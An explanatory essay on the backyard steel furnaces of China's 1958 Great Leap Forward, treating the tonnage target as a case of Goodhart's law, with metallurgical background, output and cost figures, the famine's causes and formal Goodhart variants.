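# The backyard steel furnaces of China's Great Leap Forward as a case of tonnage targets destroying value

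## What was the 1958 steel drive, and what was it meant to achieve?

The backyard steel furnaces were improvised smelters that millions of Chinese villagers, students and office workers built and ran in the last months of 1958. They were part of the Great Leap Forward, the Communist Party's attempt to industrialise the country within a few years by mobilising mass labour. In August, with four months of the year left, the party's leaders resolved to make 10.7 million tons of steel in 1958, twice the output of 1957. Most of the people who took part had never smelted anything. Some fed the furnaces with existing iron and steel goods, such as cooking pots and shovels, and much of the metal they produced was of little use. By December the government was winding the campaign down.

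Outside Chinese history, writers mostly cite the episode as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to a goal once someone uses it to steer people. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about control of the money supply, wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the steel drive, tons of steel were a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for industrial strength, which is harder to measure. China's leaders set a target for the weight of metal, with no grade, cost or use attached.

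The usual account also conflates several different things. In *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* (2011), Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese iron technology, argues that the mass campaign lasted only a few months and that small ironworks with skilled workers mattered much more. He bases this argument on how people make iron.

### From ore to steel

Iron ore is mostly iron oxide. Workers load it into the top of a blast furnace with charcoal or coke (coal that has been baked to drive off tar and gas), and blow air in near the bottom. The burning fuel gives off carbon monoxide, which strips the oxygen from the ore:

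Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

The hot iron also absorbs carbon from the fuel, up to about 4 percent of its weight. This lowers its melting point from about 1,540 °C to below 1,200 °C, so the metal, called pig iron, runs out as a liquid. It can be poured into moulds to make cast-iron objects that are hard and cheap, such as cooking pots, but it is too brittle for rails.

Steel usually contains less than 1 percent carbon. A blast furnace of any size makes pig iron, which a steelworks has to refine in a second process that burns out the excess carbon with air or oxygen. Traditional Chinese ironworkers did something similar in a small open hearth to make wrought iron, which has almost no carbon. Villagers running blast furnaces can therefore help meet a steel target only if somebody takes their iron to a works that can refine it.

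Sulphur is the other difficulty. In the furnace, sulphur from coal passes into the iron and forms a compound that melts at forging heat, so the finished steel cracks under the hammer or in the rolling mill. Removing the sulphur takes a very hot furnace and a slag rich in lime. Charcoal contains hardly any sulphur, but making it consumes forests. Wagner notes in *‘The Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel’, 1958–60* that most of the smallest Chinese furnaces burned charcoal. Those that burned coal mostly produced high-sulphur iron, which a foundry could cast but nobody could turn into usable steel.

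Size matters because a furnace produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its walls. Doubling every dimension increases the volume eightfold but the wall area only fourfold. The smallest traditional furnaces held about 0.4 cubic metres, while a large modern one holds 1,500 or more. If the two had the same shape, the small one would have about fifteen times as much wall area per cubic metre. A small furnace therefore burns more fuel per ton of iron and cools sooner if the air blast is interrupted.

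Skilled people could still make a tiny furnace work. In *The traditional iron industry in Dabieshan*, Wagner describes how they did it in a poor mountain region where Henan, Hubei and Anhui provinces meet. They washed river sand in a sluice until up to 90 percent of what remained was iron oxide, an extremely rich ore. They smelted it with charcoal while two workers drove a box bellows, then tilted the whole furnace to pour off the iron and slag. Running such a furnace well took a feeling for sounds, smells and colours that came only with a long apprenticeship. Wagner calls the attempt to carry the method to other regions a "fiasco".

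If someone with no ore puts a steel shovel into a small charcoal furnace, the steel absorbs carbon, its melting point falls, and high-carbon iron, close to pig iron, collects at the bottom. This reverses the refining done at a steelworks. If the fuel is coal, the metal also picks up sulphur, and if the fire never gets hot enough, the shovel comes out as a half-fused lump. A cast-iron pot deteriorates less because it was made from blast-furnace iron. It melts readily and comes out as cast iron again, minus whatever burned or went into the slag. At best, a foundry could use the metal to cast another pot. Steelworks remelt scrap profitably, but they control the carbon and start with things nobody needs.

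### What the steel was for

In the 1950s, China needed steel to build railways, harbours and a power grid, but the large steel plants that Soviet advisers recommended could not run until these existed. Wagner calls this gridlock, and it gave the government a sound economic reason to want more steel soon.

The drive was also meant to raise China's standing among nations. That spring, the English-language weekly Peking Review (1958) gave the aim as overtaking Britain's output of steel and other important industrial products in about fifteen years. Time's *The Year of the Leap* (1958) reported that the Leap's main slogan was "Overtake Britain". Mao Zedong, the party's chairman, went further when he spoke to his generals. In his *Address to the Enlarged Meeting of the Central Military Commission*, Mao (1958) predicted that China would make 60 million tons of steel a year within five years, enough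 to pass Britain, Germany, France and Italy. He then described the navy, the air force and the hydrogen bombs that would become possible.

China made 5.35 million tons of steel in 1957, and the target for 1958 rose quickly. The State Council published its 1958 plan that February in its official bulletin, available from the Wilson Center as *Gazette of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (1958). Peking Review of 11 March 1958 gave the original steel target as 6.248 million tons and announced that the Ministry of Metallurgy had already raised it to 7 million. According to later accounts of the leadership's June meetings, ministers offered Mao 8, then 9, then 10 million tons, until he asked why they could not simply double the previous year's output. The Political Bureau, the party's top committee, made the doubling official at an enlarged meeting in the seaside resort of Beidaihe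 from 17 to 30 August. Peking Review of 9 September 1958 reported the new target as 10.7 million tons. In six months, the planned increase over 1957 had risen from about 17 percent to 100 percent.

The target for 1959 was even higher, but the magazine's report of the August meeting did not print it. It appears in transcripts of Mao's speeches that Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, later published. Mao (1958), in *Talks With Directors Of Various Cooperative Areas*, recalled on 30 November that the enthusiasm at Beidaihe had been for 30 million tons, and attributed 10 million of that to "subjectivism", or wishful thinking. In December Mao (1958), in *Speech At The Sixth Plenum Of The Eighth Central Committee*, cut the target to between 18 and 20 million. He also admitted that he had once considered 100 or 120 million tons for 1962. At the time he had worried about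 who would use so much steel and had not asked whether China could make it.

### Four kinds of furnace

The drive began before the backyard furnaces, in 1956 and 1957, when the government responded to the gridlock by adding small local ironworks to the big Soviet-style plants. The small works took less time to build, could use small deposits of ore, and put less load on the railways. Engineers at the metallurgical ministry designed blast furnaces of 50 to 80 cubic metres and built several. At a conference in June 1957 many participants favoured 30 to 50 cubic metres, and the final report advised planners to size each works for its own district rather than the nation. One participant estimated that a plant would cost 25,000 yuan with an 80-cubic-metre furnace, 18,000 with a 50-cubic-metre one, and about 13,000 with one of under 30. An industrial worker then earned around 50 yuan a month, so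 even the smaller plants were substantial investments. The cost per cubic metre rose as the furnace shrank, which gave the engineers a reason not to build too small. Wagner thinks the strategy suited the conditions of the time.

Most writers on the Leap, Wagner complains, have confused four separate technologies:

| Kind of furnace | Typical size | Who ran it | Wagner's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
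| Small modern | 50–80 m³ | Industrial workers, perhaps 20–30 to a plant | A valuable supplement to the large plants, until the government ordered 13,000 of them |
| Large traditional | Under 30 m³ | Experienced ironworkers, as in Sichuan and Hunan | Met local needs and sent pig iron to larger works |
| Small traditional | About 0.4 m³ in Dabieshan | Ironworkers in poor, isolated districts | Useful locally, at a risk to forests and far from any market |
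| Mass-campaign | Improvised | Untrained people | A massive failure that lasted a couple of months |

Strictly speaking, only the mass-campaign furnaces are "backyard furnaces". From a distance they are easy to mistake for small traditional furnaces, because untrained people were copying those. Provincial governments were preparing brochures on very small furnaces from some time in 1957, but these described industrial plants that had many workers and cost tens of thousands of yuan, and nobody was yet proposing that farmers smelt iron at home.

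### From the Anti-Rightist Campaign to the December retreat

In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, the party removed or demoted engineers and economists who had warned of the consequences of its policies. Wagner treats their removal as the point at which the iron programme lost its restraints. In April 1958 the government announced 13,000 small steelworks with a combined capacity of 20 million tons a year. That averages about 1,500 tons each, so the planners still had proper plants in mind. Wagner, working from the 1958 issues of Peking Review, reports 50,000 small works by the end of July and 240,000 in August. The issue of 9 September gives 30,000 small blast furnaces for July and 170,000 for August. Nobody seems to have known how many there were, or how many of them ever produced iron.

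At Beidaihe the leaders believed that the 1958 grain harvest would be 60 to 90 percent larger than the 1957 harvest. They reasoned that industry now had to keep pace, and told the provincial party secretaries to put industry first. A directive of 29 August ordered the merger of farm cooperatives into people's communes, large units that ran farming, industry and local government together and could move labour between them. Newspapers published the steel decision on 1 September, and Peking Review's *Round the Week* (1959) dated the nation's turn to steelmaking from that day.

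Mao toured the provinces in September. In Anhui he visited a small ironworks, which Wagner thinks was no doubt of the Dabieshan type, and was greatly impressed by a furnace that looked as if anyone could build it. On 29 September he spoke to a reporter from the state news agency, and Wagner takes that interview as the call for everyone to go out and make iron. In the surviving extract, *The Masses Can Do Anything*, Mao (1958) asked for a large-scale mass movement in industry and scolded comrades who looked down on one as "a rural style of work". But he did not mention backyards, and he warned that the country must not sacrifice agriculture to steel. He also remarked that the masses in iron and steel were already at work, which fits the claim in Peking Review three weeks earlier that the number of steelworkers had gone from several hundred thousand to several million. The interview therefore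 seems to have endorsed a mass campaign that had been growing since the start of the month, rather than started one. If so, the campaign may have lasted closer to three months than Wagner's "couple of months", though it was still short.

The official tone changed in November. Peking Review of 18 November 1958 still praised the mass movement for dispelling "unwarranted awe" of science and its "specialists", but it also reported that party committees were telling exhausted peasants to sleep eight hours a night. On 2 December the magazine explained that the first phase had popularised smelting, and that the small furnaces would now gradually combine into proper iron and steel centres. Wagner reads this as a face-saving way to drop the campaign, and it is hard to read it otherwise. On 12 December Mao told regional officials, "I made a mistake at the Pei-tai-ho [Beidaihe] Conference". He said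 he had concentrated on the 10.7 million tons, the communes and the shelling of an island off the coast, and had not thought of other things. At the end of the month the State Economic Commission made consolidating small works a task for 1959.

### The pots and the shovels

The best-known witness to the melting of household goods is Li Zhisui, Mao's physician, who described the September tour in *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* (1994). In Hefei, the capital of Anhui, Li saw a brick furnace four or five metres high in the courtyard of the provincial party committee, with pots, pans, doorknobs and shovels melting inside. The provincial party secretary, Zeng Xisheng, picked up a hot nugget to show Mao, and samples of finished steel lay nearby. Li thought it ridiculous "to destroy knives to make knives". By Li's account, Mao also had doubts and wondered aloud why foreigners built such gigantic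 mills if little furnaces could do the job.

Li's testimony should be treated with some care. According to China Books Review's *Mao's Private Life* (2026), he claimed to have burned his diaries during the Cultural Revolution and later rebuilt his notes from memory. The Hefei furnace was also a showpiece for an important visitor, and one of Mao's secretaries later told Li that the finished samples had come from a modern factory. The memoir is therefore decent evidence that officials melted useful goods and were proud of it, but weaker evidence of how common the practice was, although Li added that furnaces all over Anhui were producing the same rough ingots.

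People may have given up their pots because the furnaces needed iron, because the new communal canteens had made home cooking pointless, or both. In November, Peking Review counted the canteens in the millions and wrote of peasants giving up the old habit of eating at home, but its article did not connect the canteens with scrap iron. Jung Chang, who was six in 1958 and lived in a compound for officials in Chengdu, made that connection in her family memoir *Wild Swans* (1991). Her family's woks and other cast-iron utensils went into the compound's furnace, and nobody missed them because the authorities had banned private cooking and everyone ate in the canteen. The canteens explain only the loss of kitchenware, however. Chang's parents also lost their bed, which had iron springs, and the furnace in Hefei was melting shovels and doorknobs.

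## How much usable metal did the drive yield, and what did it cost?

At the end of 1958 the government announced that China had met its target, with about 11 million tons of steel. Only 8 million tons of that was usable, according to Shine's *From backyard smelter to modern industry*, a retrospective from the publisher of the Shanghai Daily newspaper. The economist Yuan Gangming (袁钢明), in *中国钢铁工业* ("China's Steel Industry"), gives a national output series that also lists 8.00 million tons for 1958, so the series evidently excludes the unusable steel.

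The 8 million tons of usable steel made in 1958 were 49.5 percent more than the 5.35 million tons of 1957, and exceeded the ministry's March target of 7 million. Output of rolled steel, the bars, rails and sheets used by builders and factories, rose 42 percent, so most of the increase was real. The waste was in the other 3 million tons and in costs that a tonnage target leaves out.

| Year | Pig iron (million tons) | Steel (million tons) | Rolled steel (million tons) |
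|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 5.94 | 5.35 | 4.36 |
| 1958 | 13.69 | 8.00 | 6.20 |
| 1959 | 21.91 | 13.87 | 9.35 |
| 1960 | 27.16 | 18.66 | 11.75 |
| 1961 | 12.81 | 8.70 | 6.58 |
| 1962 | 8.05 | 6.67 | 4.69 |

In Yuan Gangming's series, steel output more than triples in three years and then falls by almost two thirds in two. China did not pass the 1960 figure again until 1971. He argues that output fell because the government had put so much into steel that the rest of the economy could not support it, and the steelworks could no longer run normally. Even so, China produced about 56 million tons from 1958 to 1962, roughly twice what five years at the 1957 level would have given. Some of that steel may have been hard to use. Rolled products fell from 81 percent of steel output by weight in 1957 to 63 percent in 1960, either because the mills could not roll much of the metal or because there were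 too few mills.

Backyard furnaces could not have contributed much to the steel made in 1959 and 1960. In August 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai reported that the small blast furnaces then operating, which ranged from 6.5 to 100 cubic metres, had a combined volume of 43,000 cubic metres. Wagner infers that the smallest furnaces had gone out of use and that a few thousand of the larger ones were still running. In September 1958 the government had claimed 350,000 small steelworks.

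### Good iron and bad iron

Zhou's report also has the most useful figures on iron. He put pig iron output for 1958 at 13.69 million tons, of which modern plants made 9.5 million, so the small furnaces made about 4.2 million. His total excludes another 4 to 5 million tons, which he described as suitable for simple farm implements and tools but not for steel.

The excluded iron almost certainly all came from small furnaces. If so, they produced between 8 and 9 million tons, about half of it fit for steelmaking. Zhou did not separate the mass-campaign furnaces from the small works run by skilled people. Some of those works were sending usable pig iron to larger plants, so probably less than half of the iron from the mass-campaign furnaces was fit for steelmaking.

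Even the good iron may not have added much to the year's steel. In 1957 China made 1.11 tons of pig iron for every ton of steel. At that ratio, 8 million tons of steel would need 8.9 million tons of iron, and the modern plants alone made 9.5 million. This is only a rough check, because foundries also use pig iron, steelworks melt scrap, and the proportions could have changed in a year. But it suggests that China was short of the capacity to refine iron, so extra iron did little to raise steel output.

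These are also gross figures. Iron from a melted shovel counted as output, and nobody subtracted the iron in the shovel. Han Yuzhu, who was 76 when Shine interviewed her, remembered taking her family's spare pots and pans to the furnaces in 1958. She also smashed the lock off a clothes chest with a stone for its copper, which cannot be made into steel. Because existing goods were melted down, the country's stock of iron grew by less than Zhou's numbers imply. It is hard to say how much less, since nobody seems to have estimated how much of the 1958 output came from household goods.

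Wagner disputes the usual explanation for the heaps of "useless" iron that lay rusting for years afterwards. He thinks this iron came from the very small traditional furnaces in remote districts, and that "in all probability" it lay there more because nobody could move it than because it was bad. His inference is reasonable, since the State Economic Commission's report at the end of 1958 called for better transport so that pig iron could reach the larger steelworks on schedule. But transport cannot be the whole explanation. Zhou excluded his 4 to 5 million tons because of what the iron was fit for, regardless of where it was, and Yuan Gangming also describes the output of the small works as crude and of poor quality.

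Fenghuangwo commune, in the Dabieshan region, is probably close to the best case. Wagner relies on a propaganda magazine for its story but finds the technical details clear enough to believe. After April 1958 the peasants there, who already knew the craft, built several hundred traditional furnaces and made 700 tons of pig iron and 100 tons of steel. That is about two tons of iron per furnace, while one of the small modern furnaces of the same year could make five tons in a day. In November the commune opened a works with proper steel converters and rolling mills, still supplied by the traditional furnaces, and by late 1959 it had replaced most of those furnaces. Elsewhere people built furnaces and got nothing. A blast furnace still stands in Qionglai County, Sichuan, one of six that residents date to the Leap, and Wagner concludes from the condition of its interior that probably nobody ever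 lit it.

### What a ton cost

In December 1958 a Chinese metallurgical journal published a survey of costs at 104 small ironworks in 12 provinces and municipalities. According to Wagner's summary, a ton of pig iron cost 250 yuan on average, about five months' pay for an industrial worker. The cheapest works, in Shanxi, made it for 108 yuan and the most expensive, in Liaoning, for 852. The article attributed the spread to differences in how regularly the furnaces ran, how efficiently the works used labour and fuel, and how much they spent on transport and management. Management accounted for between 5.3 and 30.2 percent of total costs.

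All 104 were serious ironworks using traditional technology. The article did not mention the mass-campaign furnaces, so 250 yuan is not the price of backyard iron. Backyard iron probably cost more, if labour and fuel are counted, because untrained people could hardly keep a furnace running regularly.

A much larger estimate of the total loss, 20 billion yuan, also circulates. Shine's article attributes it to Xu Yongqi, a former general manager of the steelmaker Shougang, who credited it to unnamed experts. He gave no method, and it is not clear whether he meant the furnaces or the whole steel campaign up to 1960. The article is also careless with at least one other figure, putting 1957 steel output at 3.35 million tons, which must be a slip for 5.35 million.

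The survey can be used to check the estimate of 20 billion yuan. At 250 yuan a ton, the 4 to 5 million tons of iron unfit for steel would have cost 1 to 1.25 billion yuan. If every ton had cost as much as at the worst works in Liaoning, the total would have been 3.4 to 4.3 billion. A loss of 20 billion on that iron alone would have required spending at least 4,000 yuan a ton, nearly seven years of an industrial worker's wages. So the estimate either includes large losses besides bad iron, such as lost crops and abandoned construction, or it is wrong. It might be about right for the whole steel drive, but it is not a sound figure for the backyard furnaces.

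None of these sums includes the cost of the forests cut down for charcoal. Wagner expects that even the successful works at Fenghuangwo would have had to limit production or strip the hills of trees. He infers this from the technology and does not estimate the area felled.

### Labour, land and grain

The drive did the most damage to farming. China's official figures put the grain harvest at 195 million tons in 1957 and 200 million in 1958. The harvest then fell by 15 percent in 1959 and 16 percent in 1960. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) cites estimates that between 18 and 30 million people died prematurely in the famine that followed.

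These three economists set out how much the government took from agriculture during the Leap. The farm labour force shrank by 38 million between 1957 and 1958. In 1958 the government recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities, about twice the entire industrial workforce of 1957. Communes cut the area sown with grain by more than 13 percent between 1957 and 1959, and the number of draft animals fell by 10 million between 1956 and 1958. Investment, most of it in heavy industry, rose from 24.9 percent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 percent in 1959. Because the state believed that harvests had soared, it increased compulsory grain procurement from the countryside from 46 million tons in 1957 to 64 million in 1959. The grain left in the villages fell from 273 kilograms a head in 1957 to 193 in 1959 and 182 in 1960.

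To connect these policies with the falling harvests, An and colleagues built a small model in which farmers who eat less can do less work. Grain output in year t is

Q(t) = a × L(t) × f(h(t))

where a is productivity, L is the share of the country's labour in farming, and h is each farmer's physical capacity for work. The function f rises with h, but more and more slowly. Work capacity wears down and has to be rebuilt with food:

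h(t) = δ × h(t−1) + c(t)

Here δ is the fraction of last year's capacity that survives, and c is the food a farmer eats. That food is whatever remained of the previous harvest after procurement, p:

c(t+1) = a × f(h(t)) − p(t)

The economists then simulated a planner who expects collective farming to raise productivity by 40 percent, when in fact productivity falls by 5 percent. The planner moves workers into industry and collects more grain. Farm output falls in the first year because there are fewer farmers. In the second year the planner learns the truth and sends people back to the fields, but output falls further because hunger has left the farmers too weak to work as before. This matches the order of events in 1959 and 1960.

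The model shows only that the explanation is internally consistent. To measure how much each policy mattered, the economists compiled records for 25 provinces from 1954 to 1977 and estimated a production function, an equation relating grain output to what goes into growing it. The equation included labour, land, fertiliser, farm capital (machines and animals), a measure of farmers' nutrition, a five-point weather score, the spread of communal dining, the size of the collectives and whether members had the right to leave. The economists could then calculate each factor's share of the collapse from its estimated effect and how much it had changed.

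The 2001 working paper attributes 51.7 percent of the fall in grain output to excessive procurement and 28.6 percent to resource diversion, the movement of labour and materials out of farming. Communal dining adds 17.5 percent and bad weather 16.2, while greater use of machinery and fertiliser offsets 15.8. *The Great Leap Forward*, the version Li and Yang published in 2005, attributes 61 percent to procurement and diversion together, down from just over 80 in the working paper. The revision moved about a fifth of the collapse from these two policies to other causes, which is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage. The fall is also measured from an official 1958 harvest figure that An and colleagues suspect is closer to a guess than an estimate. *China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961*, Yang's 2008 review of the literature, still names diversion and malnutrition among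 peasants as the main causes of the grain collapse, but Yang co-wrote both studies, so his review is not an independent check on them.

### How much of the famine belongs to the furnaces

The share of the collapse attributed to diversion includes the people who dug canals and reservoirs and the 16.4 million who moved to the cities, as well as those who worked the furnaces. More than 100 million peasants had already turned out for irrigation and other projects in the winter of 1957–58, well before the mass campaign for iron. If the working paper's 28.6 percent is roughly right, backyard furnace labour can explain only part of it. The wider steel drive had a larger role, because the state fed the industrial workers it recruited with procured grain.

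Wagner goes further and separates the iron and steel campaign from the famine. He argues that the campaign was "not the catastrophe which is often reported". He considers the famine the catastrophe, and attributes it to failed harvests and to inexperienced, incompetent or corrupt leadership in the communes. His case rests on his distinction between the types of furnace and on the shortness of the mass campaign, and he does not estimate how much farm labour the furnaces absorbed. The dates support him, since untrained people were smelting iron in the autumn of 1958, a year in which the official harvest rose slightly, and the large falls came in the two years after most of them had stopped. But farmers bring in much of the year's crop and sow winter wheat in autumn, so even a short campaign came at a bad time.

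The strongest evidence against separating the steel drive from the famine comes from Sichuan, the province with the most famine deaths. Bramall's *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (2011) uses county records to study the province. Sichuan's rural labour force fell by 17 percent between 1957 and 1958. Renshou County sent 30,000 farmers to make iron and steel in another county about 80 kilometres to the west, and those who stayed behind could not collect the whole harvest. Across the province, 10 percent of the 1958 crop allegedly rotted in the fields. Based on the recorded harvest of 17.89 million tons, that would have been a loss of about 1.8 million tons. At Bramall's subsistence level of roughly 200 kilograms of processed grain a head, the lost grain would have fed several million people for a year, even after allowing for the weight lost in husking.

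Sichuan was an extreme case, with a provincial party secretary who pushed industry harder than most, so its losses are not a guide to those of the whole country. Bramall also lists other ways the Leap caused hunger there, including heavy procurement, cuts in the sown area and the draining of the flooded winter fields that protected farmers against a spring drought. People doing heavy labour on steel and irrigation also needed more food. He concludes that the exact contribution of each cause to the deaths cannot be determined. This is consistent with Li and Yang, who were explaining the fall in grain output, but it means that nobody can convert their percentages into a number of deaths from steelmaking.

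Other historians hold Mao and the party leadership responsible for the disaster as a whole. One of them, Frank Dikötter, puts the deaths at over 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), which draws on provincial, county and city archives. If these historians are right, the same decisions produced both the furnaces and the procurement quotas, and it matters less which of the two took a particular farmer's food. Bramall doubts the death toll because local officials had a motive to exaggerate deaths in their reports, since doing so could reduce the grain they owed. He also finds that death rates varied almost at random between similar counties in Sichuan, which he attributes to how local officials responded to orders from above.

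The timing of the deaths in Sichuan is the hardest fact to explain if the furnaces and the famine were entirely separate. The province's death rate rose from 12 to 25 per thousand in 1958, although its recorded grain output also rose. Bramall blames the unequal distribution of food. If the recorded harvest included grain still standing in the fields when the farmers left to make iron, there was also less food to distribute than the figures show.

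## Why did a tonnage target lead people to destroy useful things?

In the autumn of 1958, a local official who reported iron by weight got as much credit for sulphurous metal or melted-down shovels as for the same weight of usable iron made from ore. The weight did not show how much fuel the furnace had burned, or how much grain went unharvested while farmers tended the furnace. The loss of the crop that rotted in Sichuan appeared only later, in the grain accounts.

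China's leaders knew that quality and cost mattered. In *Sixty Points On Working Methods*, Mao (1958) listed fourteen matters for local party committees to attend to in industry, with output targets first, quality second and costs eighth. But few of these were binding. Until 1957 the State Council set twelve mandatory targets for state enterprises, including cost reduction, labour productivity and important technical quotas. Chen Yun, one of the leaders in charge of economic planning, then drafted regulations that cut the twelve to four: output of major products, number of staff, total payroll and profits (Chen 1957, in *Selected Works*). He wanted managers to have room to adapt to local conditions, and ministries could add targets back. In a state enterprise, the profit target could still expose waste. An improvised furnace had little or no profit or payroll, so output was the only meaningful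 target of the four.

### How the quota grew on its way down

The *Sixty Points* also set out how targets should pass from the central government to the provinces. The centre would have two plans, one that it published and had to fulfil, and a more ambitious one that it kept to itself and expected to fulfil. The second became each province's compulsory plan, and the province then drew up a more ambitious one of its own. If every level below did the same, the increases would compound. For example, if four levels each added a tenth, a target of 100 tons would become 146. Steel seems to have followed the more ambitious plan even during the retreat. In the transcript of Mao's talk of 30 November 1958, an unnamed participant proposes that steel, power and communications follow the second plan and other quotas the first.

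Mao wanted officials to compare province with province, county with county and commune with commune, and said that agreed rules of comparison were "not absolutely necessary". This made modest figures embarrassing. In his speech of 19 December, Mao described how Zeng Xisheng, the party secretary who had shown him the furnace in Hefei, raised Anhui's target for moving earth and stone from 800 million cubic metres to 1.6 billion, then to 3.2 billion and 6.4 billion. Mao joked that each increase made the previous figure look like "opportunism".

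Officials had good reason to join in, because Mao rewarded supporters of the Leap and punished doubters. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) describe several cases from 1958 in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*. Ke Qingshi, the party chief in Shanghai and an enthusiast for the Leap, rose to the Political Bureau. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post, and Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun had to confess publicly to having been too conservative. Mao had linked opposition to "bold advances" with the Rightists, whom the party had just purged, in a speech at Nanning that January, printed in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. A year later, in *Speech At Conference Of Provincial And Municipal Committee Secretaries*, Mao (1959) accepted that some doubters meant well but said that others were "hostile elements". An official with doubts could not know which group his superiors would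 put him in.

The people who knew about failures were therefore often the ones who had promised success. According to Fan and colleagues, the central government depended on reports passed up level by level, and local officials staged the tours that might have shown leaders the truth. Local governments also controlled the statistical bureaus. Xue Muqiao, who directed the national bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever farm figures would please their leaders and to keep the real ones in case the central government asked. In *Intra Party Correspondence*, Mao (1959) admitted that many false statements about farm output were "the result of pressure from above".

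Even without help from below, the central planners might have noticed that the plan was impossible if they had kept estimating how much coal, iron and transport the country would need. Mao (1959), in *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, complained that they had stopped making these estimates after the Beidaihe meeting.

Bad news about steel reached the top fairly quickly. On 19 December 1958 Mao told the Central Committee that only 9 million tons of the year's steel was of good grade, enough for a little over 6 million tons of rolled products. This was close to the later official figures. In the same speech he put the grain harvest at 860 billion catties, or 430 million tons, before reducing the figure to be cautious. The actual harvest was 200 million tons. The steel figures may have been more accurate because steel had to go through rolling mills, where engineers could see how good it was,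 while nobody weighed the whole country's grain in one place. But by December the autumn harvest was over and people had already put their shovels into the furnaces.

### A village with 100 worker-weeks

Imagine a village with 100 worker-weeks of labour to use in the autumn (all numbers in this example are invented). Harvesting the whole crop takes 80 worker-weeks. The crop is worth 80 units of value, and each worker-week short of 80 leaves one unit in the field. Smelting one ton of iron from local ore takes ten worker-weeks, and there is enough ore for four tons of iron. Each ton is worth 5 units to a foundry. The village also owns tools worth 15 units, which it could melt down into one more ton of iron with hardly any work.

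| Smelting (worker-weeks) | Harvest (worker-weeks) | Iron (tons) | Value of crop | Value of iron | Value of tools | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 15 | 95 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 80 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 2 | 80 | 10 | 15 | **105** |
| 30 | 70 | 3 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| 40 | 60 | 4 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 95 |
| 40, and tools melted | 60 | 5 | 60 | 25 | 0 | 85 |

Total value rises with tonnage up to two tons, while the village is smelting with spare labour, and then falls. After that, each ton from ore adds 5 units of iron but loses 10 units of grain, and the ton from the tools adds 5 and destroys 15. An official who sees only the iron column sees steady progress from the top of the table to the bottom. If the iron is too sulphurous to use, the total stays at 95 up to two tons and then falls to 60.

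In this village a quota of two tons would do some good, but a quota of five would be ruinous. The engineers who wanted each ironworks sized for its own district were in effect recommending the third row. The example also suggests why villages were tempted to melt down tools. A ton from ore takes ten worker-weeks and a ton from shovels takes almost none, so a village short of time will be tempted to use its shovels. The shortage of shovels will be felt at the next planting, after the official has sent in his report.

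### Goodhart's law in four versions

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal. It notes that the four often occur together, and they did so in the steel drive.

The mildest variant of Goodhart's law is regressional. Any imperfect measure is partly error, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. In the 1958 survey of small ironworks, the most expensive iron cost about eight times as much as the cheapest, so a government that rewarded tonnage alone was rewarding some efficient ironmaking and some waste. But in the simple regressional model, a higher score still goes with a better result on average, so this variant explains disappointing iron better than it explains ruined tools.

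Extremal Goodhart fits this case much better. It describes a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions but breaks down when the measure reaches extreme values. In 1957 most Chinese steel came from works with trained staff, and a ton of output was usually a ton of usable steel. To double output in a few months, officials had to bring in people who had never smelted anything, and about half the iron from the small furnaces was unfit for steelmaking.

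In the causal variant, the person in charge breaks the link between the measure and the goal by intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who sites windmills using measurements of wind speed and builds so many that they change the wind. Steel output had risen with industrial strength partly because both grew out of mines, railways and skilled labour. China's leaders pushed up output directly, without expanding the things that made it useful. "Coal and iron cannot walk by themselves", Mao said at Lushan, and he admitted he had not foreseen the need for vehicles to carry them. The causal variant also fits the furnaces well, although it is hard to separate from the extremal one.

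Melting down shovels is closest to adversarial Goodhart, specifically the type that Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In the formal version, someone with an incentive to raise the measure finds a way to do so that the authorities had not considered. Here, that way was to melt iron already in people's kitchens and sheds. Zeng openly showed Mao the pots and shovels in his furnace, so the word "adversarial" is misleading in suggesting a trick. It was enough for officials to care more about pleasing their superiors than about what the metal was for, even if they did not want the drive to fail.

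### When more output does harm

In the invented village, the total falls as the tonnage rises. This is a strong Goodhart effect, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out mathematically when to expect one. They write the measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

They then consider G among the options with the very highest M, assuming first that the goal and the discrepancy are unrelated. If both follow a bell curve, enormous errors are very rare, and the link between M and G weakens only slowly as selection gets stricter. If enormous errors are fairly common, and more common than enormous successes, the highest scores come mostly from error. M and G can then become negatively correlated among the top scores, so that pushing M further makes G worse. They calculate that in such cases even a measure with a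 correlation of 0.9 to the goal can become counterproductive once someone selects more strictly than the top 49 percent. Safely choosing the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the goal is unrelated to the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. In one of their examples, the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. They use the word "strong" only for that outcome. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses it for any case in which the expected value of the goal falls as optimisation continues.

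A strong effect is likely when the easiest ways to get a very high score are also the most harmful. The steel drive probably met this condition. A properly run ironworks could raise its output only as fast as it could build furnaces and train people, but a county could add tons much faster by taking workers from the fields or melting tools. The largest gaps between tonnage and value would then have occurred where the results were worst, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example. This is an inference from how the campaign worked, because nobody seems to have estimated how tonnage and value varied from county to county.

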